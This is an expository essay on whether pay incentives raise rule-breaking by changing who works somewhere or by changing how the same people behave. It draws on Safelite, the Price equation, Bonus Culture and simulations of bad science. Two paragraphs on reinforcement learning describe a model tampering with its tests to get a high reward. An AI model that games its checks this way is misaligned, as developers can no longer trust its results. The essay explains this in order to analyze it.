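# Selection and Behavioral Change: How Incentive Schemes Produce Rule-Breakers

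## The two routes and the terms needed to compare them

An incentive scheme is an organization's set of rules for tying pay, promotion or dismissal to measured results. Examples include piece rates, sales commissions, annual bonuses and contests for promotion. Economists call a scheme high-powered when a small difference in measured results makes a large difference in reward. Such schemes often raise output, but they can also increase rule-breaking. Rule-breaking here means conduct that the organization or the law forbids, such as false reporting, theft or fraud, but not merely working slowly.

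An incentive scheme can produce rule-breakers by changing who works in the organization, if it attracts and keeps people who already break rules, or by changing what the same people do. This distinction comes from the economics of pay, but it also matters for AI, because developers train many models with rewards and some of those models learn to cheat.

Suppose a sales office employs 100 people on a flat salary, and in a typical month ten of them report sales that never took place. The office then introduces a bonus that doubles the pay of anyone who reports 50 sales in a month and gives nothing extra to anyone who reports 49. A year later, one salesperson in five files false reports. The manager may conclude that the bonus corrupted the staff. That would be right if the same 100 people still work there and ten who used to report honestly now invent sales.

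But the rate could also double without anyone changing their behavior. Perhaps ten honest people retired or moved away during the year, and the ten who replaced them had padded their figures at previous employers and applied because of the bonus. Or perhaps fifty honest salespeople left because they were tired of losing the bonus to colleagues who cheated, and the office did not replace them. The same ten false reporters would then make up one in five of the remaining fifty staff.

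Real scandals have the same ambiguity. KQED's *Investigation of Wells Fargo Sales Practices Details 'Dramatic Failure'* describes how employees at the bank Wells Fargo opened millions of unauthorized accounts to meet aggressive sales goals. The bank's board blamed a failure of culture, to which senior management had contributed. The number of accounts, however large, is consistent with all of the explanations above. The goals may have drawn in people willing to open fake accounts, driven out people who were not, or changed the conduct of ordinary staff.

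### Selection and behavioral change

Selection is a change in who is present, while each person behaves as before. When this happens at entry, because different people choose or are hired into different schemes, economists call it sorting. The ten newcomers who applied because of the bonus are an example. Someone willing to invent sales can expect to earn more from that bonus than an honest person of equal skill, so the job is more attractive to them even if they don't enjoy cheating.

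Attrition is selection at exit, where some kinds of people quit or lose their jobs more often than others. The fifty honest salespeople who left in frustration are an example. Dismissals can have the same effect. If the office fires the tenth of its staff with the lowest reported sales every quarter, honest people with poor sales are fired first, while a colleague who sold just as little but reported a few invented sales stays.

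Behavioral change, by contrast, is a change in what the same people do after the scheme changes. It is an incentive response when someone foresees the reward and acts to get it. A salesperson who has made 48 sales by the last day of the month and invents two more to earn a bonus is responding to an incentive. *Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Oyer, 2007) cites a field experiment by Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor at a telephone fundraising company, where some employees tried to collect pay for donations that nobody had made. Employees cheated less when managers audited more of the donations.

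A reinforced habit requires no such foresight. The person repeats an act because it was rewarded before. For example, a salesperson might enter an order twice by mistake, receive the bonus and hear nothing more about it. The next month they check their entries a little less carefully. By the end of the year double entries are routine, although the salesperson never weighed the gain against the risk.

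The two can look identical in a monthly report but differ when the scheme changes. If the office announces on Monday that audits have begun, a salesperson who responds to incentives has a reason to stop that day, while one with the habit may carry on until double entries stop paying. In practice the two are harder to separate. The fundraisers had to infer how often managers were checking, presumably from what happened to their own claims, so even that experiment may combine foresight with learning from past results.

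*People, Practices, and Productivity*, a review of research on pay and management (Hoffman and Stanton 2025), lists learning as a separate channel from effort and sorting, since strong incentives may lead workers to acquire productive skills faster. Workers can presumably also get better at falsifying reports. That belongs with behavioral change, because they are the same people as before.

### Lazear's study of Safelite

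The best-known attempt to separate the two routes is Edward Lazear's study of Safelite, then the largest installer of automobile glass in the United States. Lazear, a Stanford economist, did much to found personnel economics, the branch of labor economics that studies hiring, pay and promotion inside firms. By the 1990s the field had produced a good deal of theory about pay and output, but had few data to test it. Lazear obtained suitable records from Safelite through a former student, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

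Until January 1994 Safelite paid its installers by the hour. Over the following year and a half, new managers moved them to piece rates averaging about $20 for each piece of glass installed, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. An installer who did little therefore lost nothing by the change, while a fast one could now earn much more than a slow one. Lazear expected installers to work harder. He also expected the firm to attract and keep more able people, because the hourly wage had not rewarded speed.

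Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, reported that output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of this increase came from the same people producing more. Lazear and Oyer later wrote that the typical installer who worked under both schemes raised output by about 22 percent. The rest came from selection, as more productive workers joined and less productive ones left.

The split was possible because Safelite's computers recorded how much glass each installer fitted. Lazear's 1996 working paper, *Performance Pay and Productivity*, which words the split differently from the published article, uses records of 3,707 installers over 19 months. Most of them had spent time under both schemes. Lazear gave each installer a separate baseline in the statistical analysis, which compared each person's output on piece rates with the same person's output on hourly pay. This excluded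 any gain from changes in personnel, which a simple comparison of average output before and after the switch would have included. Subtracting the gain within individuals from the gain for the whole workforce gave the part due to selection.

Installers might have produced more in 1995 for other reasons. Demand for windshields depends on storms and on how much people drive, and the new managers had made other changes to the company. But Safelite switched locations to piece rates at different times, so in a given month some installers were on piece rates while others were still on hourly pay. Lazear could therefore account for whatever affected the whole company that month. By using individual baselines, he also accounted for the possibility that managers had moved their best installers to piece rates first, which would have made the scheme look more effective than it was.

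Lazear also looked for selection directly, and found clearer signs of it at exit than at entry. Turnover rose somewhat after the switch, but the most productive installers became less likely to leave relative to the least productive. The data do not distinguish people who quit from people Safelite dismissed. When both groups were on piece rates, people hired after the switch installed slightly less than those hired before it, 3.00 units a day against 3.17. The newer hires also had less experience, and Lazear judged that this probably accounted for more than the whole difference. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on how much installers improve in their first year.

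The balance between the routes can also differ between kinds of conduct within a single firm. Paid sick leave at Safelite fell by almost 60 percent after the switch, but the effect nearly vanished when Lazear compared each installer's sick leave before and after it. People who took a lot of sick leave had left, people who took little had joined, and those who stayed behaved much as before. The finding should not carry much weight, because only a small fraction of the workforce was eligible for sick pay. Still, the two routes contributed in different proportions to the changes in sick leave and output.

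The gain in output also grew with the time an installer had spent on piece rates. Lazear suggested that installers were discovering ways to work faster, but acknowledged that slower installers might instead have been dropping out and leaving a better group behind. This calculation did not give each installer a separate baseline, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Even comparing people with themselves would show only that they had changed. It would not show whether they had responded to the reward, by calculating the advantage in advance, or learned from it, by drifting toward whatever paid.

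Later summaries do not always preserve the split. Hoffman and Stanton describe the Safelite gain as "largely driven by sorting", which is hard to reconcile with the published result that about half came from the same installers producing more. Lazear and Shaw (2007), also in *Personnel Economics*, stay closer to that result and conclude more generally that when output rises after a firm adopts piece rates, part of the rise may come from productive people attracted by the new pay.

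Lazear measured output at Safelite, however, not misconduct. The firm also discouraged careless work by requiring an installer who rushed a job and broke the windshield to buy new glass and replace it unpaid before taking on any paying work. Many employers cannot check results so easily. Lazear and Oyer describe a model by the economist George Baker in which a firm cares about one thing but can pay only for an imperfect measure of it, so workers have a reason to raise the measure whether or not the firm benefits, for example by inventing sales. The Safelite figures do not show whether false reports would also divide half and half, and they may well not, since the fastest workers need not be the most willing to lie. The method of following individuals across a change of scheme can also be used to study misconduct, but it is harder to apply when people try to hide the conduct.

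### Why the split matters in practice

How an employer can reduce false reports depends on what is causing them. If the bonus attracts dishonest applicants, screening through references, background checks or honesty tests can help. If honest people are leaving, screening will not bring them back, and the employer has to find out why they go. If ordinary staff have started to cheat, even perfect screening does little, because new hires will face the same bonus. The employer then has to change the scheme itself, for example by making the bonus flatter or audits more frequent.

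Screening is also imperfect. Hoffman and Stanton report that interviewers' scores before hiring correlate with later sales in one firm and that, in other firms, job tests predict how long people stay. They also report that firms still hire some applicants who score badly. For teachers, prediction at the hiring stage has proved very difficult. These studies concern performance and tenure, but a willingness to falsify records could be easier or harder to detect.

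Changing the scheme can affect selection as well as behavior, since the scheme attracted people in the first place, but it probably affects selection more slowly. Lazear and Shaw point out that people need time to move to the jobs that suit them, so a new pay plan may achieve less in its first years than later. By the same reasoning, an office that abolishes its steep bonus keeps the staff the bonus attracted for a while.

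Shrinking a bonus may weaken its effect on behavior more than its effect on who takes the job. Lazear (2003), in *Output-Based Pay*, considers a manager who knows whether a new product line will make money and must decide whether to join it. The owner would have to hand over every extra dollar of profit to give the manager full incentives, but a tiny share of profit on top of the market wage is enough to attract the manager only when the line is profitable. The model does not address misconduct, and a tiny bonus would sort real applicants far less neatly because they also care about things like location and colleagues. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that halving a bonus would halve its appeal to people who expect to cheat.

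A firm that mistakes one route for the other can make serious mistakes. Lazear and Shaw give the example of hedge fund managers, who earn more than commercial bankers and receive more of their income as performance pay. Someone who ignored the differences between the groups might conclude that performance pay makes people productive, extend it to the bankers, and gain very little. A similar error is possible with rule-breaking. If salespeople on commission file more false reports than salaried clerks, it does not follow that the clerks would start lying if their employer put them on commission.

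### Where reinforcement learning comes in

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by reward. The model receives a task and takes an action, such as writing a piece of code. A scoring procedure, such as a set of automatic tests, gives the result a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that well-rewarded actions become more probable in similar situations, and repeats the cycle many times. The model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the model tampers with the tests and receives a high score for it, training makes tampering more probable too. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score by means its designers did not intend.

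The same model remains throughout training while its behavior changes, which suggests behavioral change rather than selection. The change is more like a reinforced habit than a response to incentives, because the update works whether or not the model foresees any reward. But a single model can behave in several distinct ways, sometimes called component policies. It might write honest code on most attempts and tamper with the tests on a few. If training makes the tampering more frequent and leaves each way of behaving otherwise unchanged, the result looks much like the sales office after its honest staff have left. Whether selection or behavioral change is the better description depends on whether a salesperson corresponds to the whole model or to one of its behaviors.

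## Models of who a scheme attracts, who it keeps and who changes

In the sales office, either route alone could have doubled the rate of false reports. More often, both operate at once. When they do, even a manager who knew what every salesperson did, and what each would have done under the other scheme, could not give a single figure for each route's contribution.

Suppose there are three types of staff. Sixty percent are honest and never invent a sale. Thirty percent are pressured, meaning they report truthfully on a flat salary but cheat when a steep bonus depends on their figures. The remaining 10 percent are opportunists, who cheat under either scheme. Laboratory experiments, covered in the next section, have found people resembling all three.

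On the flat salary only the opportunists cheat, so 10 percent of the staff break the rules. The office then introduces the bonus. Over the following year many honest people leave, and the mix becomes 30 percent honest, 45 percent pressured and 25 percent opportunist. The pressured staff now cheat too, so the rate of rule-breaking is 70 percent. The table below also gives the rates for the old staff on the bonus and the new staff on the flat salary, two combinations that never occurred.

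| Staff mix (honest / pressured / opportunist) | Flat salary | Steep bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Old: 60 / 30 / 10 | 10% | 40% |
| New: 30 / 45 / 25 | 25% | 70% |

The bonus would have added 30 points even if nobody had joined or left, because the pressured staff would have started to cheat. The change in staff would have added 15 points even on the flat salary, because the share of opportunists rose from 10 to 25 percent. The other 15 of the 60 points come from the pressured group growing from 30 to 45 percent of the staff. This effect requires both the larger group and the bonus, so statisticians call it an interaction.

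Because the two effects interact, the share attributed to each depends on which change is counted first. An analyst who adds the bonus first and then changes the staff goes from 10 to 40 to 70 percent, and attributes 30 points each to behavioral change and selection. An analyst who changes the staff first goes from 10 to 25 to 70 percent, and attributes 15 points to selection and 45 to behavioral change. Both calculations are correct. One could average them, but the manager would learn more from the table, which shows the effect of reversing each change. Abolishing the bonus and keeping the current staff would bring the rate down to 25 percent, while keeping the bonus and somehow restoring the old staff would bring it down to 40.

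The same difficulty affects Lazear's equal split of the productivity gain at Safelite between selection and behavioral change. If the installers who left would have responded less to piece rates than those who stayed, part of what Lazear counted as behavioral change was an interaction with selection.

### The Price equation

Biologists meet this problem when the average of some trait changes from one generation to the next. Parents with the trait may have had more offspring, or offspring may differ from their parents. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains a formula for separating the two, devised by George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London. The formula does not require living things. It works for any two groups, such as a firm's staff in January and in December, as long as each member of the later group corresponds to one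 member of the earlier group:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

For the sales office the symbols have the following meanings.

- *z* is a person's conduct under the old scheme: 1 if the person cheats and 0 if not. Its average, z̄, is the rate of rule-breaking, and Δz̄ is the change in that rate.
- *w* is the person's share of the later workforce divided by the same person's share of the earlier one. In biology this is fitness. Someone who leaves has a *w* of zero. The average of *w* over the original staff is always 1.
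- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of the two, which equals the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive if people who already cheated were more likely to stay. This is the selection term.
- Δ*z* is the change in one person's own conduct, and E is an average over the original staff. E(*w*Δ*z*) is therefore the average change within individuals, with each person counted in proportion to *w*. Biologists call it the transmission term.

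The derivation starts with the new rate, which is the average of each person's new conduct, *z* + Δ*z*, weighted by *w*, or E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Subtracting the old rate, E(*z*), leaves E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Because *w* averages 1, E(*wz*) − E(*z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*.

Departures alone could have produced the new mix in the example. Suppose the office starts with 100 people and hires nobody. Forty-eight honest and 12 pressured salespeople leave, while all ten opportunists stay. The remaining staff of 40 has 12 honest people, 18 pressured people and ten opportunists, or 30, 45 and 25 percent. Each person who stayed used to be one hundredth of the workforce and is now one fortieth, so *w* is 2.5.

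Only the ten opportunists cheated at first, so the average of *w* times *z* is 10 × 2.5 ÷ 100, or 0.25. Subtracting the original rate of 0.10 gives a selection term of 0.15. The 18 pressured people who stayed each changed from 0 to 1, so the within-person term is 18 × 2.5 ÷ 100, or 0.45. The two terms add up to 0.60, which is the observed rise of 60 points.

This form of the equation counts the interaction as change within individuals, but other arrangements are equally correct. The within-person term is the sum of E(Δ*z*), the average change across all the original staff (0.30), and Cov(*w*, Δ*z*), the interaction (0.15). Counting the interaction as selection instead gives 30 points for each route. Price's version is more practical for someone working from personnel records, because it gives the 60 leavers a weight of zero. Calculating E(Δ*z*) separately would require a guess about how they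 would have behaved on the bonus.

Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, so it follows from the definitions of its symbols and predicts nothing. Critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that this is useful information for someone who does not yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation provides a general definition of selection. A definition can't identify causes, however. The covariance in the sales office would be 0.15 whether honest people left in disgust, lost their jobs for low sales or happened to receive better offers elsewhere. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* goes further, arguing that there are many correct equations like Price's, but that none is meaningful in general without a model that suits the case. Deciding whether to attribute 15 or 30 points to selection in the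 office therefore requires some account of why people left and why they cheated.

Most offices also hire, and new employees have no counterparts on the earlier staff. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, derived a broader equation that allows for migration and contains Price's as a special case. For a workforce, the extra term can be written as *n*, the newcomers' share of the later staff, times the difference between their rate of rule-breaking and that of the people who stayed. Suppose the office of 40 hires ten people, nine of whom file false reports. Newcomers are then a fifth of the staff, and their rate is 90 percent, compared with 70 percent for the rest. The extra term is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, which raises the overall rate to 74 percent.

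Those 4 points are harder to interpret than the rest. The nine newcomers may be opportunists whom the bonus attracted, or pressured people who would have reported honestly on a salary. The office never observed them on a salary, so an investigator cannot distinguish sorting from behavioral change using its records alone. The investigator would also need the newcomers' records from previous jobs, or some other measure of their honesty taken before they joined.

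The result also depends on which trait the investigator tracks. Mann's *The Price Equation Since Price* extends the equation to categories, so it describes changes in the distribution of types as well as in an average. In the example, a pressured person is pressured both before and after the bonus. Nobody changes type, so the entire change is selection if the investigator tracks types. If the investigator tracks acts instead, three quarters of the change is behavioral by Price's accounting. When types change only in frequency, biologists often use the closely related replicator equation, which a later section applies to reinforcement learning.

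### The cost of lying

So far the types have been only labels. One way to explain them is to suppose that people differ in how much guilt or discomfort they would feel about inventing a sale. A person's cost of lying is the smallest sum that would compensate them for that feeling. They lie when the gain, after allowing for the risk of punishment, is greater than this cost.

Suppose that on a flat salary an invented sale earns the manager's goodwill, worth about $20, while under the bonus it earns $500. Opportunists would invent a sale for less than $20, pressured staff would need between $20 and $500, and honest staff would need more than $500. The labels therefore depend on the scheme. If the office raised the bonus to $5,000, some of the honest 60 percent would count as pressured.

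The cost of lying also affects who wants the job. In Lazear's model, a manager joins a new product line if *a* + *b*π > *W*, where *a* is fixed pay, *b* is the manager's share of the profit π, and *W* is what the manager could earn elsewhere. The same comparison works for a salesperson once we add the possibility of a false report.

In a simple example, one job pays $3,000 a month plus a $2,000 bonus for meeting a sales target, and another pays a flat $4,200. An honest salesperson who meets the target half the time can expect $4,000 from the bonus job and will prefer the flat salary. Someone equally skilled, who minds lying only as much as losing $400, can invent the missing sales in the other months. Each false report is then worth $1,600 to them, which raises the expected value of the bonus job to $4,800. If nobody checks and *c* is smaller than *B*, being willing to lie adds (1 − *p*)(*B*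 − *c*) to the value of the job, where *p* is the chance of meeting the target honestly, *B* is the bonus and *c* is how much the person minds lying, in dollars.

Steep pay should therefore attract people with low lying costs most strongly when the bonus is large, the target is hard to meet honestly and audits are rare. If any of these conditions fails, differences in ability can matter more. A very good salesperson who meets the target nine months in ten expects $4,800 without lying, and would expect only $160 more with a lying cost of $400. A scheme that mainly attracts people like this may recruit a workforce about as honest as any other, or even a more honest one if able people tend to dislike lying more. Reliable audits have a similar effect because they remove the advantage of being willing to lie, so that only the ability to sell matters.

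Pay that depends on a target is uncertain, so it appeals to people who tolerate risk. The same people may also be less afraid of getting caught, in which case a steep scheme could attract people who lie more than average even though they feel as guilty about it as anyone else. But where detection is unlikely, a false report can protect a worker's pay in a bad month, so the scheme may suit cautious people who feel little guilt about lying. If a study finds that cheats prefer bonus pay, it would therefore also need to measure their ability and tolerance of risk before concluding that they prefer it because they are cheats.

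In one version of their model in *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) assume that workers are equally productive but differ in how much they care about duties that the bonus does not reward, such as looking after a customer's long-term interests. If a firm offers several combinations of fixed and variable pay, the more conscientious workers never choose a higher bonus rate than their colleagues, and they may choose a lower one. They spend more of their effort on the unrewarded duties, so a high bonus rate is worth less to them.

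This kind of sorting works only if conscientiousness affects what people earn. Bénabou and Tirole also consider workers whose presence benefits their colleagues but who spend their effort the same way as everyone else. These workers rank pay schemes as everyone else does, so no choice of schemes can separate them from the rest. Likewise, in the lying-cost example, a person who never needs to invent a sale, or could never get away with it, loses nothing by being honest and has no reason to avoid the bonus.

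### Competition for talent

The main part of *Bonus Culture* concerns a different form of sorting, in which workers care equally about their unrewarded duties but differ in talent. Firms use pay to compete for the talented workers, and this changes how workers behave.

Each worker in the model divides effort between two tasks. The firm can measure output in one of them, such as sales or trading profit. It cannot measure the other, which might consist of cooperation, long-term investment or avoiding legal risks. The worker's utility is

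*U* = *va* + (θ + *b*)*y* + *z* − *C*(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is effort on the unmeasured task and *v* is how much the worker cares about it. Effort on the measured task is *b*, and θ is talent for it, which the worker knows and the firm does not. The firm pays a bonus rate *y* for each unit of measured output and a fixed wage *z* (unrelated to the *z* in the Price equation). *C* is the cost of effort. The key assumption is that effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. When *y* rises, the worker therefore puts more into measured output and less into everything else.

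Firms in the model understand this. If they could observe talent, they would all choose a moderate bonus rate that balanced the two tasks, and competition for good workers would affect only fixed wages. But firms cannot observe talent, so if one offers talented people a high fixed wage, untalented people will claim to be talented and collect it. A high bonus rate is harder to exploit this way, because it is worth more to someone who produces more. Competing firms therefore offer talented workers a higher bonus rate than they would otherwise want to pay, so that the contract is unattractive to less talented workers.

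A numerical example with illustrative values shows the size of the effect. Suppose the cost of effort is *a*²/2 + *b*²/2 + *ab*/2, *v* is 1, and the firm gains 1 from a unit of effort on the unmeasured task and 1.5 from a unit of measured output. The best bonus rate is then 1, and the worker puts effort of about 0.67 into each task. If talented workers produce one sixth of a unit more than the others and make up no more than a third of the workforce, competition pushes their bonus rate up to 1.25. With no change in their talent or values, their effort on measured output rises by half, to 1.0, and their effort on the unmeasured task falls by a quarter, to 0.5.

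Each firm in this market would be better off if all of them paid smaller bonuses. A firm that raises its bonus rate ignores the harm to its rivals, which must distort their own pay to keep their best people. Bénabou and Tirole quote Sandy Weill, the former head of Citigroup, who told the US commission on the financial crisis that Wall Street firms copied each other's pay because their people would otherwise have left. An employer with no rivals, by contrast, does not have to bid for talented workers. It gives less talented workers too weak a bonus, so that talented workers gain little by accepting the same contract. In the model, total welfare is therefore highest when competition for workers is moderate.

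This makes it harder to attribute a rise in misconduct to one route. Suppose a study follows the same traders across a change in pay and finds that all of the rise took place within individuals. The traders did change, but the bank may have adopted the steep bonus only to attract or keep talented people. In that case, a motive of selection caused the behavioral change, and the remedy might lie outside the bank. Bénabou and Tirole show that a legal cap on bonuses can restore the best balance between tasks because it stops firms from outbidding one another. A cap can also do harm if firms respond by competing with less efficient kinds of reward.

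The model in *Bonus Culture* is mainly about neglected duties, which need not involve breaking any rule. A model by Marinovic and Povel, which *Bonus Culture* discusses, is closer to false reporting. In it, chief executives' pay depends partly on the performance they report. They can inflate their reports, but doing so has some personal downside, which could include the psychological discomfort of lying. Competition for talented executives again ties their pay more strongly to performance and leads to more misreporting. Unlike in *Bonus Culture*, the firms' real performance always improves.

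Evidence that the process occurs in practice is weaker than the theory. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 2013 survey by the law firm Labaton Sucharow, which asked financial services employees in the United States and Britain whether they would be likely to trade on inside information to make $10 million if they could not be arrested. Thirty-eight percent of those with less than ten years' experience said yes, against 9 percent of those with more than twenty. Bénabou and Tirole take the gap as a sign of declining ethics and a large change in culture. They may be right, but a survey taken at one moment cannot rule out that newer staff were more willing to break the law before they joined, or that people willing to do so leave the industry before they reach twenty years.

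### Selection without any response to the incentive

Rule-breaking could in principle spread through selection alone. The best-known model of such a process comes from research on science, where many universities hire and promote people largely for the number of papers they publish. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated this practice and found that it ruins research methods even if no scientist ever cheats or adjusts to the reward. They compare the process to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks lengthened because animals with longer necks got more food and left more offspring, not because individual animals stretched them.

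The simulation contains 100 laboratories. Each has a fixed power, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and a fixed effort, from 1 to 100, which represents the care it takes to avoid false results. Each also has a replication rate, the proportion of its studies that repeat published work.

At each time step, a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀*e*, where *e* is its effort, so more careful laboratories start fewer studies. One new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory obtains a positive result with probability *W*, its power, if the hypothesis is true, and with probability *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*) if it is false. For new hypotheses, journals in the model publish every positive result and no negative ones.

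The laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives the conventional false-positive rate of 5 percent. The equations then imply the following output for laboratories that test only new hypotheses.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

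A laboratory that takes less care publishes more because it works faster and because more of its false hypotheses appear to be true.

After each round of research, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again and creates a new laboratory that copies the methods of the one with the most accumulated reward from publishing. This represents a successful professor's student setting up independently. Occasionally the new laboratory's effort or power differs slightly from its parent's, and is as likely to be higher as lower. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times for each set of conditions, for a million time steps each time.

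When power could vary and effort stayed fixed, power and the false positive rate both rose to their maximum, until every study gave a positive result. Smaldino and McElreath consider this case unrealistic because others can measure at least part of a laboratory's power and demand that it meet a standard. They therefore held power at 0.8 and let effort vary. Effort fell, and the share of false findings rose.

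In the Price equation, the selection term accounts for nearly all of this decline. No laboratory changes its methods during its lifetime, and the small differences between parents and offspring mostly cancel out. The extra term for newcomers is unnecessary, because every new laboratory has a known parent. Laboratories with low effort have more descendants, and the selection term measures this covariance.

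Smaldino and McElreath also tested whether checking would help. They let laboratories repeat each other's studies and set the penalty for a finding that failed to replicate at 100 times the reward for publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell close to its minimum, though more slowly. With enough replication, careful laboratories can do better on average than careless ones, but the careless laboratories lucky enough to escape detection have the highest totals. The best performer in each group of ten founds the next laboratory, so the highest totals matter more than the average. Similarly, in a firm that promotes only its highest earner, audits could make cheating unprofitable for the typical employee while most of those promoted were still cheats whom the auditors had missed.

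Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and reproduced all but one of the original patterns. When laboratories could pass on their own replication rates, replication rose from 1 percent to about 8 percent in the original program. In the new version, it rose to nearly 100 percent after some 730,000 time steps and then fell again. The difference came from a coding error in the original, which always used the starting rate instead of each laboratory's own. In the corrected model, replications first spread because journals always accept them, and quick, careless replications spread fastest. Once effort was low enough, careless new studies brought even greater rewards, so replication declined. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a published correction. The false-positive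 rate still ended at about 67 percent, so their conclusion stands.

*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) more seriously challenges the assumption that care never benefits a laboratory. In its model, laboratories use effort to choose better hypotheses as well as to test them. The share of a laboratory's hypotheses that were true rose from 1 percent with minimal effort to nearly 25 percent with very high effort. Since true hypotheses produce more positive results, a careful laboratory that cut corners could end up publishing less as a result. High effort became stable and false positives stayed rare, even without replication. Giving every laboratory the better hypotheses regardless of effort did not have this effect, because effort then gave no advantage in choosing them.

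Decline remained possible, however. Stewart and Plotkin's model has two stable outcomes, and a scientific field that starts with too little effort still falls to the lowest level. The good outcome also requires methods capable of very low error rates. With the figures above and no replication, the most careful laboratory must be able to keep false positives to 8 percent or less. Rewarding output therefore selects for bad conduct only when bad conduct produces more of what the scheme rewards, after allowing for all its side effects. In a sales office where cheats lose repeat customers, for example, honest staff might earn the larger bonuses.

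It is uncertain how far selection explains real problems in science. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although methodologists had been complaining about low power since 1962. This pattern would appear if careless laboratories kept outcompeting careful ones, but also if scientists knew that small studies were an easy way to publish and acted accordingly. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that both probably contributed, but say the evidence cannot settle the question.

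Smaldino and McElreath's model also leaves room for behavioral change. Methods can spread when students found new laboratories or when an established laboratory imitates a more successful one, which they say would speed up the decline. Imitation would be selection among methods, since each method stays the same while some become more common, but it would be behavioral change in the laboratory that adopts a new method. The same mathematics can describe both imitation and replacement. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, which use a copying process of this kind, adopting a new strategy can represent a professor retiring and a new one taking over. An investigator therefore couldn't tell from average methods over time whether scientists had been replaced or had changed their methods, and would have to follow individual laboratories, as Lazear followed individual installers.

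If selection is responsible for rule-breaking, urging people to behave better will achieve little, because those who listen will tend to lose their places to those who do not, so the rules for who survives have to change. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, tested such changes in an extended model where laboratories need grants to do research. Giving grants by lottery among laboratories that met a standard of rigor reduced false findings effectively, even though universities still favored productive scientists. Better peer review and the publication of negative results made the lottery more effective. Without funding that favored rigor, those two reforms could still reduce the number of false findings in journals, but they were less likely to improve laboratories' methods.

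## Laboratory experiments in which people choose how they are paid

The honest, pressured and opportunist salespeople in the earlier example are fictional. An experimenter can look for real people like them by paying the same participants under two schemes in turn and comparing what they report with what they did. Letting the participants then choose a scheme shows which of them each scheme attracts.

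### What random assignment leaves out

Most experiments on cheating assign people to conditions at random. With enough participants, the groups then have about the same average honesty, ability and tolerance of risk. If people on one scheme cheat more than people on another, the scheme must have changed their behavior.

Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010), in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, compared three pay schemes. In each of seven paid rounds, 158 business and economics students at a Canadian university had one minute to make as many words as possible from a set of letters. Students on a piece rate earned 40 cents a word. Those on a target scheme earned $3.60 for each round in which they made at least nine words, and nothing otherwise. In a tournament, roughly the best 15 percent in each round earned $3.60. Another student marked each workbook, but participants could overrule the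 marks and wrote down their own totals. Students handed in their workbooks without names, but each workbook contained a unique set of letters in an unpaid final round, so the researchers could match it to the student's report.

Output was about the same on all three schemes. Students on the target scheme overclaimed by an average of 4.3 words, compared with 1.5 on the piece rate and 1.6 in the tournament. They were also more likely to cheat the closer they came to the target of nine words. Some of the false claims were probably mistakes, since about a quarter of those that students made by overruling a marker did not help them earn a bonus. When Cadsby and colleagues counted only claims that paid, the target scheme still produced more cheating, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They ran only one session for each scheme, so differences between the sessions could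 have contributed to the result.

The experiment shows behavioral change but not selection, because the students did not choose how they were paid. Houdek, Bahník and colleagues (2021), in *Selection effects on dishonest behavior*, nevertheless cite it as evidence that people who are willing to cheat prefer performance pay. A single student made 38 of the 79 false claims on the piece rate, so if the students had chosen their own schemes, the amount of cheating on each would have depended heavily on which one that student chose.

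Houdek (2017) argues in *A Perspective on Research on Dishonesty* that random assignment therefore gives a poor idea of how much cheating to expect in real workplaces. He borrows an example from Lazear and two other economists. A random sample of people would include many who are afraid of heights, but few people with that fear build skyscrapers. Similarly, the average student may cheat only a little when an experimenter makes it possible, but the applicants for a job that paid whatever employees claimed to have earned, with no checks, would probably not resemble the average student.

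An experiment that lets people choose their pay scheme can reveal this kind of sorting, but only if the experimenter has measured each person's honesty beforehand. Otherwise the experimenter, like the sales office with its ten new employees, cannot tell whether a scheme attracted liars or led people to lie.

### A tournament, first imposed and then chosen

Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, took both steps with 119 students at the University of Queensland. Each student received a sheet with 20 grids of numbers and had five minutes to find two numbers in each grid that added to exactly 10. Ten of the grids had no solution. The students knew that some had none, but not how many. They then put the sheet in a box that nobody would open until they had left, and wrote on a separate slip how many grids they had solved. The researchers later used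 code numbers on the sheets and slips to compare the two.

The students did this three times. On the piece rate, they earned one Australian dollar for each grid they reported. In the tournament, the experimenters paired them at random, and the student who reported more earned two dollars a grid while the other earned nothing. Half the students began with the piece rate and half with the tournament. The third time, they chose between the two, and those who chose the tournament competed with others who had also chosen it. Students received no feedback between tasks and were paid for only one of the three, picked at random at the end.

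When the experimenters imposed the tournament, 63 percent of students overstated their results, compared with 45 percent on the piece rate. The same students worked under both schemes, so the rise was behavioral change. The average lie was no larger in the tournament. Students also solved fewer grids in the tournament, an average of 3.2, compared with 4.5 on the piece rate. Faravelli and colleagues suggest that someone who already intends to lie gains less from solving another grid.

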